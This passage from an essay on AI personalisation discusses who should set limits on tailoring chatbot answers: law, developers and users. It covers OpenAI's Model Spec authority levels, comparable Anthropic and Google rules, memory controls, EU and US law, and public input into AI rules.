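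The evidence for the three-layer answer comes from studies of its parts. A list of required facts narrowed the gap between what teenagers and adults learned about quitting smoking. Americans on both sides of most issues approved of a short paragraph for each side, and people found it more acceptable for a system to use their explicit choices than to infer their traits. Nobody has yet tested the layers together, and they may work less well in combination. A user who skipped the facts and the range and read only the tailored part would be no better off than with tailoring alone. Ghosh and colleagues note that most work on pluralistic AI relies on automated scores or expert judgments, neither of which would show what users skip.

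## Who sets the limits on tailoring

A layered answer still doesn't settle how far the tailored part may go. A user might want simpler words, an answer that takes her religion for granted, or agreement that cinnamon can replace her insulin, and someone has to decide which of these the model may give her. Kirk and colleagues, who support tailoring only within limits, propose dividing that decision between the law, the companies and the user.

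### Bounds at three levels

In one proposed scheme, the law forbids personalising a model to produce content that is already illegal, such as child abuse material or incitement to genocide. Within the law, each company sets its own limits, for ethical or commercial reasons. One developer might let users align a model with far-left or far-right values, while another allows only more centrist positions. Within both sets of limits, users decide everything else, such as the reading level, the style and what the model remembers.

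An earlier version of the proposal, *Personalisation within bounds* (2023), distinguishes restrictions (what a model must not do) from requirements (what it must do). For instance, a company could require a model to present several viewpoints on whether to legalise cannabis, no matter how a user has personalised it. The 2023 version also distinguishes companies that provide models from companies that build applications on them. Model providers have the most power, because every application built on a model inherits its limits.

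The table applies the scheme to the three requests.

| Request | Law | Company | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain vaccines in simpler words | Has no objection | Has little reason to interfere | Decides |
| Answer from the standpoint of my religion | Allows it | May allow it, and may require the answer to name its standpoint | Chooses the standpoint |
| Agree that cinnamon can replace my insulin | Often does not forbid the false statement | Must decide whether to forbid it | Can ask, but gets it only if the company allows it |

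The insulin request exposes a gap in the scheme. A false medical claim can be deadly without being illegal, and Kirk and colleagues leave companies free to decide whether to protect users from such claims. They acknowledge that the 2023 version gives no principles for deciding what belongs at each level, except for content that is already illegal. A rule that everyone gets the same facts would fill this gap, but the scheme doesn't require companies to adopt one.

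Another difficulty is that when anyone can download a model, someone with enough skill and computing power can remove the provider's limits from their copy. *Personalisation within bounds* assumes that companies will act in good faith or that regulators will make them, but neither does much to stop a person running a modified copy at home.

### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI publishes its own bounds in the Model Spec, a document describing how its models should behave. The company released the current version on 29 October 2026, with a post called *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), explains that each principle has one of five levels of authority:

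- Root: no instruction in a conversation can override it.
- System: only OpenAI can change it, for example according to the user's age.
- Developer: companies building on the model can change it.
- User: the user can change it with an explicit instruction.
- Guideline: it can give way to context, without an instruction.

The Model Spec sets truthfulness and objectivity as user-level defaults, which users can change by explicit instruction. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says these defaults "shouldn't quietly drift based on vibes", whereas an explicit instruction makes the change visible. The October version keeps that approach. Users can ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not adopt one because it thinks they want to hear it, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). The model should therefore answer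 as a Catholic theologian would if a user asks it to, but not merely because her past chats suggest that she is Catholic.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), from a year earlier, shows in detail how the default works. On factual questions, the model should emphasise the position with the strongest scientific support. If asked whether euthanasia should be legal, it should describe laws, norms and cultural views without taking a stance, but it should say plainly that slavery is wrong if asked whether that should be legal. When there are several significant views, it should give the strongest arguments for each and divide its attention according to "their level of acceptance and evidential support". This doesn't settle how to treat a popular falsehood, and neither does the roadmap's definition of a reasonable answer.

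In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the October 2026 version with its predecessor and found them similar in philosophy and practice. His main new criticism is that many of the added examples have obvious answers, so they don't show what OpenAI wants in difficult cases.

OpenAI also promises that personalisation in ChatGPT and its other consumer products will never override a principle above the guideline level. Mowshowitz reports that the set of promises that includes this one has not changed. Read literally, the promise conflicts with the rule that a user can explicitly set objectivity aside. But "personalization" here probably means adjustments that the system makes from a profile or past chats, which would make the two compatible.

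On that reading, a stored belief about cinnamon can't change what ChatGPT says about insulin. An explicit request is a harder case, because under the 2025 text a user can ask for invented government statistics for a satirical article. But a person who wants reassurance before stopping her insulin isn't writing satire, and OpenAI promises ChatGPT users easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information.

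People who use other companies' applications have less protection. In one of the 2025 examples, a developer instructs the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and OpenAI accepts that the end user may not know about the instruction. OpenAI encourages developers to keep the promises it makes for ChatGPT but doesn't require them to. In Kirk and colleagues' terms, the application provider has chosen the perspective, and the user may think she is getting the model's ordinary answer.

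### Other developers' rules

Anthropic trains Claude on a document it calls a constitution. Under the January 2026 version, Claude should by default give balanced information on questions where informed people disagree because of their values or because the evidence is ambiguous, and should not volunteer its own opinion on them. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should say so, even if the answer is unwelcome. Google's published guidelines for its Gemini app are similar. *Claude's new constitution* (2026) warns that Claude's outputs may not always live up to the constitution, and OpenAI says that its models don't yet fully reflect its Model Spec.

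| Developer | Several views | A plain conclusion | What a user may change |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | On most moral and political questions | On settled facts and grave violations of human rights | The perspective, by explicit request |
| Anthropic | Where informed people disagree over values or unclear evidence | Where the evidence is clear | The perspective and style, within limits set by Anthropic and the business using Claude |
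| Google | Where there is no clear answer | On established facts | The opinions Gemini expresses, by instruction |

All three allow one-sided writing on request, but none treats a request for a perspective as permission to misinform. In one of Google's examples, a user asks for arguments that the moon landing was fake. Google says Gemini should explain that the landing was real, though it may mention the popular claims. Anthropic lets Claude write a persuasive essay it doesn't agree with, because the user knows the essay isn't Claude's sincere view. But Claude's sincere statements must meet a standard of honesty that users can't switch off.

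xAI has published system prompts, the standing instructions given to its chatbot Grok. A July 2025 version allowed Grok to ignore a user's demand for a partisan answer to a subjective political question, which gave users less control than the other companies do. Meta said when it released Llama 4 in April 2025 that it wanted the model to be able to articulate both sides of a contentious issue. That is an aim for the model, and anyone who downloads Llama can train it towards something else. Microsoft's draft code of conduct is mainly about keeping humans in control of AI, and Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, reports that it is meant to guide models from 2027.

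Published rules are useful only if someone checks whether models follow them. In November 2025, Anthropic released a test of political even-handedness with 1,350 pairs of prompts, each pair asking for the same kind of help from opposing sides. A grader model judged whether both requests got equally good help. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 97%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. The models are old, and the main grader was a Claude model. The test also gave the models no user profile, so it doesn't show whether a model leans towards the politics of the person asking. Running the same pairs with a conservative's profile and then a liberal's would directly test whether models follow the rule against inferred perspectives.

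### Controls over memory

A user can correct a wrong guess only if she can find it. In 2025, OpenAI described ChatGPT's memory as having two parts, saved memories and past chats. Users could read and delete the saved memories, and could separately stop the system from drawing on past chats. Temporary chats did not use or create memories. Deleting a conversation did not delete a memory saved from it, so a user who wanted to remove her religion from the record had to check both her saved memories and her past chats. Anthropic and Google introduced similar private chats in 2025, and Claude's users could also read and edit a summary of what Claude remembered.

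These controls work best for facts the user stated. An inference that a model makes anew from old chats may never appear on a list, and a model can still guess at someone's identity from the current conversation when memory is off.

The October 2026 Model Spec addresses part of this problem. According to 日本時事新聞, it tells the model to carry over preferences and corrections so that users don't have to repeat themselves, but also to distinguish what a user said from what the model inferred. The model must not make unsupported claims about what the system has stored, deleted or forgotten. In one example, a user who once asked the model not to let her order sweets on impulse now wants a lava cake. The model should ask whether this is a deliberate exception or whether she would like to wait, because ordering it without comment would ignore her earlier request and refusing would take that request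 too far.

That approach would suit contested questions too. If a user once asked for answers from a religious standpoint and now asks about assisted dying, the model can ask whether she wants that standpoint again. However, Mowshowitz reports that under the new guidance the model should also use context silently or naturally where possible. This avoids irritating remarks about a user's job or hobbies, but a short notice would be worth the interruption when a memory affects which side of an argument she reads.

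### Which laws reach a chat assistant

Existing law covers parts of the problem, mostly through rules written for something else.

| Rule | Relevant content | Does it reach chat assistants? |
|---|---|---|
| US order on federal AI purchases (2025) | Models must be truthful and ideologically neutral | Only those that federal agencies buy |
| EU data protection law (GDPR) | Limits on profiling and on the use of sensitive data | Yes, if they process personal data of people in the EU |
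| EU Digital Services Act | Very large services must offer recommendations without profiling | Only if the service counts as a platform or search engine |
| EU AI Act | A ban on manipulative or deceptive techniques that cause significant harm | Yes |

President Trump signed the US order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", in July 2025. It tells agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles. Models must be truthful about facts and acknowledge uncertainty, and developers must not intentionally build partisan judgments into their outputs. The second principle exempts judgments that the user's prompt calls for or that are readily accessible to the user, so an agency's model could still write a one-sided brief on request. The order doesn't regulate public chatbots, though a company that sells the same model to agencies and the public may prefer to train it only once.

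The GDPR has the most direct effect on tailoring. It defines profiling as automated processing that evaluates personal aspects such as someone's interests or behaviour, a definition that fits an inferred user profile well. A company generally needs explicit consent or another listed exception to use data that reveals religion, political opinions or health. Inferring a user's faith from her chats therefore carries a legal risk that following her typed instruction largely avoids. The GDPR also restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects, but an answer about car-free streets would hardly ever count as such a decision.

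The Digital Services Act was written with social media feeds and search results in mind. It requires services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer at least one version of their recommender system that isn't based on profiling. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users for ChatGPT's search feature in 2025, but this duty begins only once the European Commission designates a service. It is also unclear whether a written answer counts as a recommendation. If it did, a designated service would have to offer an untailored answer as an option.

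The AI Act's ban could cover a chatbot that exploited a user's profile to deceive her into a seriously harmful decision, but ordinary slant falls far short of that threshold. None of the three European laws requires a chatbot to show a user more than one view.

### Who decides what is reasonable

Since the law leaves so much open, the main dispute is between users' freedom to choose and the protection of shared knowledge. Kirk and colleagues suggest that John Stuart Mill's harm principle would let people personalise a model as they like, provided they don't harm others. In their reading, Michael Sandel and Jürgen Habermas would treat users as members of a community who should not make choices that undermine the common good.

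The case for letting users decide is strong when they want a particular perspective. A religious user who asks what her tradition teaches about Saturday work harms nobody, and a company that insisted on adding five secular views would be treating her as if she couldn't know what she had asked for. The new Model Spec, in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, warns that a model risks "paternalism or worse" if it privately decides what someone "really" wants. The model's role is to raise considerations the user may have overlooked and leave the decision to her.

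The case for protecting answers from tailoring is strongest for facts. If parents at one school get different answers about whether measles is dangerous, their private choices affect each other's children. Letting users choose the perspective but not the facts removes much of the conflict, but someone still has to decide which claims are facts and which views to include by default.

At present, companies mostly set the limits on tailoring. Kirk, Hale and Vidgen (2024), in *Large Language Models (LLMs)*, object that small groups of developers, researchers and annotators shape the values of systems that hundreds of millions of people use. Newspaper editors also decide which views are reasonable, but their readers can buy another paper, and no paper reaches as many people as a chatbot does.

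In its reply, OpenAI admits that it doesn't want to decide moral questions for everyone, and says this is why it gives users so much control. It also argues that a cleverer model wouldn't solve the problem, because intelligence alone doesn't settle how to trade values off against each other, and that people therefore need written rules they can read and dispute. This is a good argument for publishing the rules, but it doesn't show that a company should write them.

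A more ambitious reply is to ask the public. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, had about 1,000 Americans propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, then trained a model on the result. The public's principles overlapped with Anthropic's own by only about half, so asking people made a difference. OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people around the world in 2025 and changed some of the Model Spec in response. It is now asking the public where they disagree with the balance in the new version, according to *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026).

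But the company still chooses whom to ask, what to ask them and which answers to adopt. At OpenAI, a group of staff from across the company approves the final text. Public votes can also exclude the small minorities whom pluralistic alignment is meant to serve. Public input is better for finding views the company has missed than for excluding views by vote.

If governments set the limits, people will still disagree about where those limits should be. The US order requires neutrality, yet it names "diversity, equity, and inclusion" as an example of ideological dogma, a description many Americans would reject. Competition between companies gives users some choice, but it can also reward models that flatter them.

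A company could make its power easier to challenge by publishing the positions its model will not present as reasonable, the reason for each, and a way to appeal to people outside the company. A critic could then argue that a particular view was wrongly excluded, which is difficult when the rule refers only to "significant views".
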